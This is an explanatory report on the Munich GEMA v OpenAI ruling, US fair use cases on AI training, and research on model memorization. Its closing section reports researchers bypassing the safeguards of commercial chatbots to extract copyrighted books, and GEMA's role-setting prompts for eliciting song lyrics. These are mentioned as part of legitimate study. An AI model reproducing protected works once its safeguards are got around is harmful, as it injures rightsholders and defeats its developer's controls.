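# The Munich GEMA v OpenAI ruling and American fair use decisions on AI training

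## The stages of copying and the two copyright systems

Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Copyright gives authors, for a limited time, the exclusive right to copy their works and to license others to do so. AI companies have copied many works without a license, and authors, publishers and music companies have sued them in Europe and the United States. Courts have begun to decide whether training a model on a work requires permission, and whether a model that can reproduce the work also requires it.

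On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce. The claimant was GEMA, a collecting society, which licenses and enforces rights for many authors. Earlier that year three American trial judges had ruled differently on whether AI training was fair use, a defense that allows some unlicensed uses. One of those cases ended when Anthropic, the developer of Claude, settled a claim about pirated books for $1.5 billion.

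These outcomes are hard to compare directly. The judges applied different law, and often they were looking at different acts of copying.

### From web page to answer

One of the nine songs was "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach. Its words can pass through an AI company's systems in four stages.

The company first collects a dataset. A program downloads web pages, including one that contains the lyric, and other software converts each page to plain text and stores it with millions of others. This is copying in the familiar sense, because the company now has a file in which anyone can read the full lyric. Companies also get data from other sources, such as the library of pirated books that Anthropic had built up. The source of a copy can matter legally even where the later use is lawful.

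In the next stage, training, software loads the text into working memory and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software compares the prediction with the real lyric and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The same process runs on every other text in the dataset. The copies in working memory are short-lived.

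After training, only the model's weights remain. Most passages have only a faint statistical influence on them. Some texts, especially ones that occur many times in the dataset, influence the weights so much that the model can reproduce large parts of them. This is called memorization. The model contains no readable copy of the chorus of "Atemlos", which is why the parties in Munich could describe the same model so differently. According to IP Helpdesk's *German court rules in favour of music rights management organisation against OpenAI* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had retained specific pieces of the songs, while OpenAI replied that the models store no lyrics and only generate probable text from patterns.

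The last stage is output, when a user asks for the chorus and the model generates it token by token on the screen. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that GEMA did its own sampling of ChatGPT and found the lyrics reproduced, sometimes word for word and sometimes with slight changes.

Outsiders can normally observe only this last stage, so they have to infer the earlier ones from it. The Munich judges compared the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts and concluded that it had memorized the songs, without knowing what was in OpenAI's training data. In New York, where *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI, the same need for evidence led to a dispute over about 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. The publishers wanted to search them for passages from their articles, but OpenAI objected that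 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims.

Copying can also skip the middle stages of the chain. Many chatbots can fetch a web page when a user asks a question and write the answer from it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A lyric can reach the screen this way even if the model never trained on it. *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, is largely about such retrieval. In that case, a Hungarian publisher objects to how Google's Gemini chatbot uses the publisher's news articles.

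Judges have divided the chain of copying at different points. In the Hungarian case, the Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, uses separate headings for training and the steps before it, the trained model, and the chatbot's answer (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* drew his line much earlier, between using books for training and keeping pirated copies in a central library. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim's *생성형 AI의 학습 데이터 사용 및 출력물에 관한 저작권 침해* (2025) notes that the American rulings of 2025 concentrate on training and leave open who is liable for infringing output. Allowing training on a book does not settle whether a model may recite it, so much of the apparent conflict between Munich and California comes from the courts ruling on different stages.

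### A closed list and an open defense

European copyright law gives authors broad control over copying. Article 2 of the 2001 InfoSoc Directive, which each member state had to write into its own law, gives them the exclusive right over reproduction "by any means and in any form", including indirect copies, temporary copies and copies of only part of a work. This wording is broad enough to cover the stored file and the short-lived copy in memory, and the Munich court held that it also covers the weights. Article 3 adds a separate right over making works available to the public, which matters when a chatbot shows a lyric to its users.

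A use that falls under the author's right needs permission unless an exception covers it. Advocate General Emiliou stressed in a dispute over music sampling that the directive's list of exceptions is exhaustive and that member states cannot add to it, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union*, a law firm's note on his opinion. The European legislature can add to it, and in 2019 it created the text and data mining (TDM) exception, on which AI companies now rely. This exception permits copying for the automated analysis of texts and data, under conditions that include lawful access to the work.

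Under this system, OpenAI had to find a provision that covered its use in the Munich case. It invoked the German version of the TDM exception and a provision on works that appear only incidentally in something larger, and it also argued that rightsholders had implicitly consented. The court rejected all three arguments. OpenAI could not then argue that its use was reasonable on the whole because, as Shin & Kim point out, Germany has no general fair use clause, whereas South Korea does. The judges also refused to extend the TDM exception to promote innovation, because they found its wording clear.

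European law includes some weighing of interests in the "three-step test". An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Judges can use the test to narrow a listed exception but not to create a new one.

American law also gives authors a broad right to control copying. It has no special exception for text and data mining. An AI company relies instead on fair use, which Congress set out in section 107 of title 17 of the United States Code. The section mentions purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples, and it leaves the range of possible fair uses open. In every case the court has to consider four factors:

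1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education. Under this factor courts ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character.
2. The nature of the work. Copying from a novel or a song is harder to justify than copying from a factual record.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was, in relation to the whole.
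4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

No single factor decides a fair use case, and the party that copied has to prove the defense. Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an introduction to how the first AI rulings applied these principles.

Because the statute gives factors and few rules, lawyers argue largely from earlier cases about other technologies. For example, the Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' organization, filed a brief in the New York litigation that goes through the precedents OpenAI's side relies on, including rulings on Google's book scanning, image search engines and the reverse engineering of software. The Alliance tries to show that AI training differs from each. It also cites the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which it reads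 as having weakened several of those precedents.

An open-ended defense like fair use can cover a technology that no legislator foresaw. But a company may learn only after years of litigation whether its copying was lawful, and the answer may not apply to the next company. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) describes this limit in the two California rulings of June 2025, each of which depended on the evidence in its own case. The US Copyright Office had concluded a month earlier that some training uses may be fair and others not.

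The closed list of exceptions has not so far made European law on generative AI more predictable. European law defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. The Munich judges concluded that the exception covers preparing a dataset but not copying works into a model. A year later, Szpunar interpreted the same provision and concluded that it generally permits using protected works for training. The European uncertainty is narrower than the American one because it concerns the meaning of a few sentences, and a single court in Luxembourg can resolve it.

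### Which decisions bind whom

Most decisions in this field are not final, and some will never bind anyone beyond the parties. The Munich judgment is a first-instance ruling, from the first court to hear the case. It orders OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose the extent of the copying and the revenue from it, and to pay damages. Each breach of the ban on reproduction carries a fine of up to €250,000. Other German judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they are free to decide otherwise. OpenAI had announced by December 2025 that it would appeal. An appeal would go to a higher regional court, which can reconsider both facts and law, and possibly then to the Federal Court of Justice.

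American trial rulings have the same limited reach. Two judges of the same federal court in northern California, neither bound by the other's ruling, decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* two days apart. Both found the training before them to be fair use. Yet the law professor Contreras (2026) reports that the *Kadrey* judge considered such training usually unfair, and that Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers argued the case poorly.

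Appeals have a greater effect in the United States than in Germany, because a federal appeals court sets precedent for every federal trial court in its region, or circuit. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Ross had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial judge had allowed an interlocutory appeal, which takes place before a case is over. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) notes that he described the questions on appeal as "hard".

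This was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It does not bind judges in New York or California, where the best-known suits against chatbot makers are. Even a judge within the Third Circuit could find that it does not apply to a chatbot case, because the panel stressed that the dispute did not involve generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question nationwide.

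The European Union instead relies on the Court of Justice for a common interpretation of its law. Any national court that doubts the meaning of an EU rule can pause its case and refer the question to the Court of Justice. That court interprets the rule, and the national court then decides the dispute. A court of last instance must refer the question if it needs the answer, with narrow exceptions, such as when the answer is already obvious.

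Official accounts differ on how widely the Court of Justice's answer applies. According to the European Parliament's *Preliminary reference procedure*, it binds, strictly speaking, only the courts that deal with the case, though other courts should take it into account much as they would a ruling of their own supreme court. Lenaerts (2026), the president of the Court of Justice, goes further in *A Constructive Dialogue*, holding that the interpretation has authority in all pending cases in every member state where the same rule applies. The difference would be small in practice for a German appeals court, which could ask the Court of Justice a further question but could hardly substitute its own interpretation.

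The Munich judges referred no questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They thought the law was clear and noted that *Like Company v Google* would bring clarification anyway. That may prove optimistic. According to the Court's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He still gave his views on training, but he warns in the opinion that some of what he writes on the hypothetical questions is provisional. His opinion does not bind the Court, but if the judges follow his advice on this point, their judgment could leave the training question open, and a German court would have to refer it again or answer it alone.

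A settlement binds only those who take part in it. In a class action, where a few claimants sue on behalf of many, this includes every member of the class who did not withdraw in time. A settlement creates no precedent, and it usually prevents a higher court from reviewing the earlier ruling. The *Bartz* decision is now in that position, since the $1.5 billion settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). Other disputes are being settled in part. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a running map of the litigation by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, marks the record companies' suit against the music generator Suno as one-third settled. The map listed 139 American copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August 2026. In the New York cases against OpenAI, requests for a ruling without trial were pending in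 October.

### Main decisions, February 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Case and court | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, federal trial court, Delaware | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal in September 2026 |
| 23 June 2025 | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal trial court, Northern California | Training was fair use; the library of pirated books was not | Settled |
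| 25 June 2025 | *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal trial court, Northern California | Fair use | As of July 2026, no interlocutory appeal on fair use; trial scheduled on other issues |
| 11 November 2025 | *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich Regional Court I | Infringement in the model and in outputs | First instance; OpenAI announced an appeal |
| 2026 | *GEMA v Suno*, Munich Regional Court I | Court applied American fair use law | First instance |
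| July 2026 | *Bartz v. Anthropic*, federal trial court, Northern California | $1.5 billion settlement approved | Binds the parties and the class; no precedent |
| 29 September 2026 | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Third Circuit | Ruling against Ross upheld | Precedent within the Third Circuit |
| 3 November 2026 | *Like Company v Google*, Advocate General at the EU Court of Justice | Chatbot answers may infringe; training generally permitted | Opinion only, not binding; judgment pending |

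## What the Munich court decided in GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA filed its claim, case number 42 O 14139/24, at the Munich Regional Court I on 13 November 2024. According to MediaLaws' *Gema v. OpenAI*, the defendants were OpenAI, LLC and OpenAI Ireland, Ltd. The American company had offered ChatGPT to European users since its launch on 30 November 2022, and the Irish company took over the service on 14 December 2023. The judgment is published as LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) ("LG" is the German abbreviation for a regional court).

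GEMA had been preparing since May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, when it changed its standard contract so that it could opt out of text and data mining on its members' behalf. In December 2023 it wrote to OpenAI's parent company and pointed to the opt-out on its own website. Late in 2024 it signed special agreements with the lyricists and publishers of nine songs, which gave it exclusive rights over the use of those lyrics in AI systems. Its lawyers sent OpenAI a formal warning on 6 November 2024 and went to court a week later. OpenAI argued that the agreements were invalid, but the judges upheld them.

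The case went to the court's 42nd Civil Chamber, which specializes in copyright, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). The chamber heard both sides on 29 September 2025. That day, GEMA declared in *Europe’s first AI policy lawsuit* that the proceedings had shown that copyright law applies to the way AI systems work. The chamber issued its judgment on 11 November.

### GEMA's tests

The case concerns two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany in April 2025.

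GEMA's lawyers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with short questions in German. They gave a song's title and asked for its lyrics, the lyricist and the chorus, then for the first and second verses. They used the ordinary chatbot for GPT-4, and for GPT-4o they used custom agents, which are versions of ChatGPT that a paying customer can configure. They switched off web search in these agents, so the lyrics could not have come from a page the chatbot had just looked up. They also told each agent that it was an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. In further tests, they asked for a song's guitar chords and, if they got only chords, asked for the words too.

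OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked the answers by trying its prompts repeatedly and by setting up the agents as lyrics experts. To show how far a user can steer the output, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose answers together formed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". One answer was the product of six times six, and another was the surname of the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer, because "neuer" also means "new". The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, whose few plain questions steered the output far less. However, they relied on the wording of GEMA's questions and did not separately discuss the instructions to the agents, which OpenAI could still raise on appeal.

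OpenAI did not dispute that the songs had been in the training data. The judges found that the lyrics were too long and complex for a model to produce them by chance.

Because every song came back with some changes, OpenAI described nearly all the answers as hallucinations, the usual term for false or invented output. The amount of original text varied a good deal:

| Song | Lyricists | Original text in ChatGPT's answers |
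|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Kristina Bach | Large parts of the lyric |
| "Bochum" | Herbert Grönemeyer | Large parts of the lyric |
| "Junge" | Jan Vetter | Large parts of the lyric |
| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | Rolf Zuckowski | Large parts of the lyric |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | Rolf Zuckowski | Large parts of the lyric |
| "Über den Wolken" | Reinhard Mey | First verse and chorus, word for word |
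| "Es schneit" | Rolf Zuckowski | Chorus, with different punctuation; invented verses |
| "36 Grad" | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer | Chorus of 25 words, word for word; invented first verse |
| "Männer" | Herbert Grönemeyer | First four lines, 15 words in all; the rest contained invented text |

OpenAI argued that some of these fragments were too short for copyright to protect, so the judges analyzed the last four songs in the table line by line. They found the 15 words of "Männer" protected because of a deliberate repetition at the start of each line and an original contrast between outward strength and inner fragility. The invented lines around a genuine passage did not help OpenAI, since the passage remained recognizable.

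### The holdings

The court's main conclusions were these:

- GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized the nine lyrics, and a memorized lyric is a reproduction even if it exists in the model only as probability values.
- The TDM exception does not cover a copy of a work that remains in the model.
- OpenAI could not use the separate exception for research organizations, because it had not claimed to reinvest all its profits in research or to act under a state-recognized public mandate.
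- The provision on incidental works requires a main work beside which the lyrics are insignificant, and OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as one.
- Rightsholders who put lyrics online do not thereby consent to AI training, which was not a use they had to expect.
- OpenAI reproduced the lyrics again in ChatGPT's answers and also made them available to the public.
- OpenAI, and not the user, is responsible for those answers, because the prompts were simple and did not dictate the content.
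- The exceptions for quotation, pastiche and private copying do not cover the answers.

The judges also found that OpenAI had acted at least negligently, because it had known about memorization since 2021. That year, researchers reported extracting more than 600 passages of training data, word for word, from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the company had helped confirm the matches. OpenAI argued that the law was unsettled. The judges agreed, but held that a company that takes a legal risk when the law is unsettled is still negligent.

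### The orders

The injunction has two parts, one for the language models and one for the chatbot's answers. Both cover the lyrics in whole or in part, and the second also covers altered versions. The court can punish a breach with a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The order gives GPT-4 and GPT-4o as examples of the infringement, but its wording refers to language models in general, so OpenAI could also breach it with a newer model that had memorized the same lyrics.

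OpenAI must disclose its copying and revenue from the day each of the two companies began offering ChatGPT in Europe, so that GEMA can calculate its loss. So far the court has only declared that OpenAI is liable for damages. Loudest's *OpenAI Loses Landmark Song Lyrics Copyright Case In German Court* reported that the exact sum "was not disclosed", but the court had not set one.

The remaining orders are minor. OpenAI must pay €4,620.70 toward GEMA's legal fees from before the lawsuit, plus interest, and 80% of the costs of the case. Once the judgment is final, GEMA may publish the orders at OpenAI's expense on a quarter page of the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper.

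OpenAI warned that the injunction might force it to withdraw ChatGPT from Germany, and asked for a transition period of at least six months. The judges refused because OpenAI had known of the infringement since GEMA's warning letter a year earlier and, by its own account, needed only six months to train a new model. They did not consider the ban disproportionate, because other companies offer the same technology and OpenAI could take a license. OpenAI also asked to pay compensation instead of stopping the infringement. German law allows this only if the infringement was neither intentional nor negligent, and the court's finding about the 2021 study ruled that out.

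GEMA can enforce the injunction before the appeal ends if it puts up €200,000 as security for each of the injunction's two parts, in case a higher court reverses them. OpenAI had asked for security based on the profit it would lose by switching off its models, but the judges found that it had not substantiated its figures.

### The claim that GEMA lost

GEMA also wanted to stop OpenAI from attributing the altered lyrics to the original lyricists. It based this claim on the general right of personality, which German courts derive from the constitution. That right can protect a person against being named as the author of something they did not write.

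The court dismissed the claim. For "36 Grad" and "Junge", ChatGPT had named the bands, 2raumwohnung and Die Ärzte, rather than the lyricists. For the other songs, the judges reasoned that the right protects authors against being credited with someone else's work, while these answers were altered versions of the authors' own. A wrong line affects a lyricist's professional life, where the right protects only against serious harm such as stigmatization. GEMA's fallback argument, based on an author's right to decide how a work is credited, failed because the injunction already forbids the altered versions.

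GEMA bears 20% of the costs because of this defeat. The defeat had little practical effect, though, because OpenAI may not show the altered lyrics under any name.

### Why the court did not ask Luxembourg

GEMA, the eventual winner, asked the judges to pause the case and refer it to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that both sides had suggested a referral, but LG München I records a request only from GEMA, dated 12 June 2025. GEMA thought the Hungarian court's questions in *Like Company v Google* described the technology imprecisely, and it wanted the Court of Justice to have a better set of facts.

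The Munich judges trusted the Court of Justice to understand the copyright problem in the Hungarian case despite the flaws in the questions. They declined to refer their own case to that court because they had no doubts about the law.

The judges' confidence is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same judgment. When they discussed OpenAI's negligence, they accepted that no supreme court had settled the scope of the reproduction right or of the TDM exception, and that lawyers had no clearly prevailing opinion. Judges can be sure of their own reading of a disputed rule, but a dispute over a rule of EU law is the usual reason for a referral.

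### Not a ban on unlicensed training

Many accounts describe the ruling as broader than it is. The day after the judgment, the law firm Grünecker wrote in *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) that the court had found training language models with copyrighted works to be an infringement. GEMA's side encouraged the same impression in Music Week's *GEMA welcomes German court ruling on ChatGPT copyright case*, saying that OpenAI should have acquired rights for "training and operating ChatGPT". Even an editor's headnote to the published judgment places copying during training outside the TDM exception without mentioning memorization.

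The court held that the exception applies in principle to the training of language models. A company may use software to extract information from the works in a dataset, such as rules of syntax and common relations between words, and store it in the model. GEMA had not challenged the copies that OpenAI made for its dataset. The infringement began when the model memorized the lyrics themselves. De Bandt's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* correctly states that the exception can cover training as long as the model does not memorize protected works. Förster (2026), a German law professor, draws the same line in his lecture slides. Because OpenAI lost on memorization, the judges did not have to decide whether GEMA's opt-out was valid.

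In one sentence, however, the judges wrote that the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works at all if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorization. They did not say whether that condition is met, but they recorded among the facts of the case that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from producing training data. OpenAI had also argued that it could not make a trained model unlearn a particular text. A later court could use those statements to reach a far wider prohibition than this court's ban, which applied to nine songs.

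### OpenAI's response and the appeal

On the day of the judgment, OpenAI said that it disagreed with the ruling and was "considering next steps", according to Briefly's *German court rules against OpenAI in music copyright case*. It also said that it respected creators' rights and was having productive conversations with many organizations. In *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*, MLex expected the appeal to center on whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction. OpenAI would naturally target that question because the first part of the injunction depends on it.

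The appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court as case 6 U 3662/25 e. In July 2026, the entry for LG München I's judgment in Bavaria's case-law database still showed no date for an appeal decision. OpenAI had told the first court that it expected to wait about 18 months for the appeal hearing, which would put the hearing around May 2027. By then the appeal judges may have the Court of Justice's ruling in *Like Company v Google* to consider.

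## Is a memorized work a copy inside the model?

The first part of the Munich injunction forbids OpenAI to reproduce the nine lyrics in its language models, even if no user ever asks for them. The order makes sense only if a model's weights can be a copy of a song. If they can, a company that installs a model on another server also copies every work the weights contain, and so does anyone who downloads weights that a developer has published. Courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that they could order the destruction of an infringing model too.

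The parties in Munich disagreed about what "memorization" means. Cooper and colleagues say a model has memorized a text if someone could reconstruct the text by examining the model in any way. They distinguish this from extraction, which means getting a model to produce specific training data in its output. The Munich judges used "memorization" in a similar sense, for cases where training carries a whole text into the weights instead of only drawing information from it. OpenAI told the court that researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean that a model can answer certain prompts with text identical to its training data, a definition that leaves open what the model contains.

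### The Munich argument

The judges reached their conclusion in five steps:

1. Copyright law covers reproductions in any form.
2. A reproduction exists even if people need technical equipment to perceive the work.
3. GPT-4 and GPT-4o produced the nine lyrics, or recognizable parts of them, in answer to simple questions.
4. The lyrics are too long and complex for the models to have produced them by chance.
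5. The weights must therefore contain the lyrics, which makes them a reproduction.

Earlier cases firmly support the claim about form. German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. LG München I lists examples that European and German judges have already accepted as reproductions: the digital version of a printed work, a song compressed as an MP3 file, a thumbnail of a photograph, and fleeting fragments of a broadcast in a satellite decoder's memory.

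The judges answered two objections about the weights with comparisons to file formats. The first objection was that weights hold only probability values. The judges replied that an MP3 file is still a copy, even though the encoder changes the recording a great deal by discarding sounds that people cannot hear. The second objection was that no particular part of the model holds the song. The judges adopted a law journal article's comparison to progressive JPEG, an image format that scatters a picture's information across the file.

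These comparisons show that a work can survive in an altered, incomplete or scattered form and still count as copied, but they do not show that a given model holds a given song. An MP3 encoder is designed to preserve one recording, and any player then restores the same music every time. Training adjusts one set of weights to an enormous number of texts, is not designed to preserve any of them, and loses most of them. An MP3 of "Atemlos" therefore contains the song by definition, but someone has to prove separately for each song that a model contains it.

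The step about perception is less controversial. The Court of Justice treats a phone's memory card as carrying a copy of the music stored on it, even though nobody can hear the music without the phone. In the Munich case, the equipment needed to perceive the lyrics was a chatbot and a screen. OpenAI argued that German law requires a way of playing back the work repeatedly. The judges replied that the legislature included the phrase about repeated playback in 1965 to make clear that records and tapes were covered, not to narrow the right. They added that GEMA had obtained all nine lyrics again in further tests.

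The step from outputs to weights has drawn more criticism. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned what ChatGPT could be induced to say, plus some assumptions about what this reveals about the weights. The judges never examined the weights, and they held that they didn't need to settle how memorization works in detail. Their conclusion is still hard to escape as a factual inference, because GEMA's questions contained little more than a song's title and ChatGPT had no web search, so the words had to come from the model. The judges cited an article in which Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann make the same point about memorized text, writing that "there is nowhere else it could be" than in the model's weights.

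The outputs are weaker evidence of how much of each song the weights contain. The judges wrote that the models had taken over the lyrics completely, but the outputs they saw included only 15 original words of "Männer" and a 25-word chorus from "36 Grad". Copying a protected part is enough for infringement, so that conclusion does not depend on the models containing the full lyrics. But the finding of complete copies goes beyond what the outputs show, and OpenAI could challenge it on appeal.

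### Ruling out chance

The judges excluded chance in two sentences. A calculation that Cooper and colleagues use shows why length matters so much.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on all the tokens before it. The probability that it produces an exact passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones came out right. Suppose that a passage has 50 tokens and that the model gives the correct token a probability of 90% every time. The probability of the whole passage is 0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times:

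0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

So a model that is right nine times out of ten at each step would still reproduce the passage only about once in 194 attempts. With 100 tokens the figure falls to about 0.003%. The result is very sensitive to the probability of each token:

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the exact 50-token passage | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | Once in a quadrillion attempts |
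| 87.1% | 0.1% | Once in 1,000 attempts |
| 90% | 0.5% | Once in 194 attempts |
| 99% | 60.5% | Three times in five attempts |

Cooper and colleagues found that one of Meta's early Llama models would complete a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* word for word in about 35% of attempts. They treat anything above 0.1% as evidence of memorization, because a model rarely reproduces 50 successive tokens of original prose even that often unless it has memorized them. The test is strict in one respect, because a single wrong comma counts as a failure, although a court would still recognize the passage. In later work, some of the same researchers often obtained a nearly exact version on the first try, even for passages close to the 0.1% threshold.

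The calculation supports the Munich judges on the longer lyrics, but it also shows that length alone does not show that a model has memorized a text. A model can continue the list of the months without having memorized any particular author's text, because each word is predictable. The 15 words from "Männer" might make up 20 tokens. If a model had a 50% chance of predicting each token correctly, it would produce the passage by chance about once in a million attempts, but at 90% it would do so about once in eight. For short passages, the argument depends on how unusual the wording is. The judges had already found the contrast in those lines original, and OpenAI had conceded that the song was in the training data.

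### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denied that its models store or copy specific training data. It argued that the weights reflect relationships between tokens across the whole dataset. It said that "Atemlos" contributed to the weights, as did every other text, but that no one can point to a set of data in the model that embodies the song. With all earlier technologies, OpenAI argued, an expert could always identify the data that represented the work, even if it was in fragments. It added that the probability of a lyric does not exist in the model until a user's prompt triggers the calculation.

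The table above suggests a stronger version of this argument than the one OpenAI made. Before any rule cuts off unlikely tokens, a language model gives every possible text some probability, even if tiny, including songs that nobody has written yet. In a weak sense, it "contains" them all. Whether it contains a copy of "Atemlos" is therefore a matter of degree, and a court has to decide how probable a text must be to count as a copy, which it doesn't have to do for an MP3 file. The Munich judges required only that the model be able to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognizably reproduce the lyrics, and they did not say how probable.

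Another objection is that memorizing a work is different from reproducing it. A singer who knows "Atemlos" by heart can perform it on request, but nobody thinks the singer's memory infringes copyright. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* accepts that models memorize, but argues that the law gives authors an exclusive right over reproduction, not memorization. Atilla-Aydın (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court stretched the concept of reproduction far beyond its purpose. Part of this criticism concerns the temporary copies made during training. That part doesn't apply to the ruling, which rests on what remained in the models afterwards.

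To the point about probabilities, GEMA replied that the weights are fixed once training ends, and that the same input always leads to the same probabilities. It said ChatGPT's answers vary because the system then picks tokens partly at random, which is a design choice. For memorized text, the correct tokens have probabilities close to 100%, so the system still outputs the lyrics. OpenAI disputed that token selection is a separate step after the model, and said it continues to adjust the weights after the main training.

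Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the Munich judges considered it irrelevant whether the model stored the lyrics as they were or merely "reflected" them in its parameters. They also rejected the demand for an identifiable set of data. Some scholars had derived a similar requirement from decisions of the Court of Justice, including one that denied copyright protection to the taste of a cheese. The Court had reasoned that taste is subjective and that authorities must be able to identify a protected work precisely. The Munich judges pointed out that this requirement applies to the work, and a song lyric easily meets it whatever form the copy takes.

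On balance, OpenAI's description fits most texts in a training dataset, but not the ones the model can reproduce at length. The singer comparison is weaker than it looks because a company can copy the weights file exactly and send it anywhere. The missing threshold is a gap in the judgment that matters for doubtful fragments, but it would hardly help OpenAI with a lyric that ChatGPT outputs when asked for it by title. Conventus Law reports that the same court later applied its reasoning to music in *GEMA v Suno*.

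The Court of Justice could settle the matter for the whole European Union, but it may not do so soon. Szpunar (2026), in his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, discusses the trained model in the part on questions he advised the Court to dismiss as hypothetical.

### How much models memorize

GEMA told the court that memorization affects at least 1% of training data, while OpenAI called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug". A court could not decide a case from either description, because it has to know whether a particular model has memorized a particular work. Earlier research mostly reported average memorization over random passages, but Cooper and colleagues set out to measure it for individual books.

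The researchers took 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers had used for training. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose published weights let them read the probabilities directly. For each book, they took a 100-token passage, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* alone yielded about 27,000 overlapping passages.

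Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

This method shows what the weights contain better than it shows what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers supplied real text from the book at every step and tested models that continue a text rather than chatbots. GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT no lyrics, so their test was harder to pass in that respect.

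Commercial chatbots also have safeguards against reciting protected works. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking until it refused, reached the end or used up the researchers' budget. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they obtained these results:

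| Model | Developer | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 4.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The figures do not rank the models by how much they have memorized, because the settings differed between models and a model can refuse to produce text that its weights still contain.

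The results varied even more between books. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still under copyright, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. But they recovered nearly all the text of two of the books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less text.

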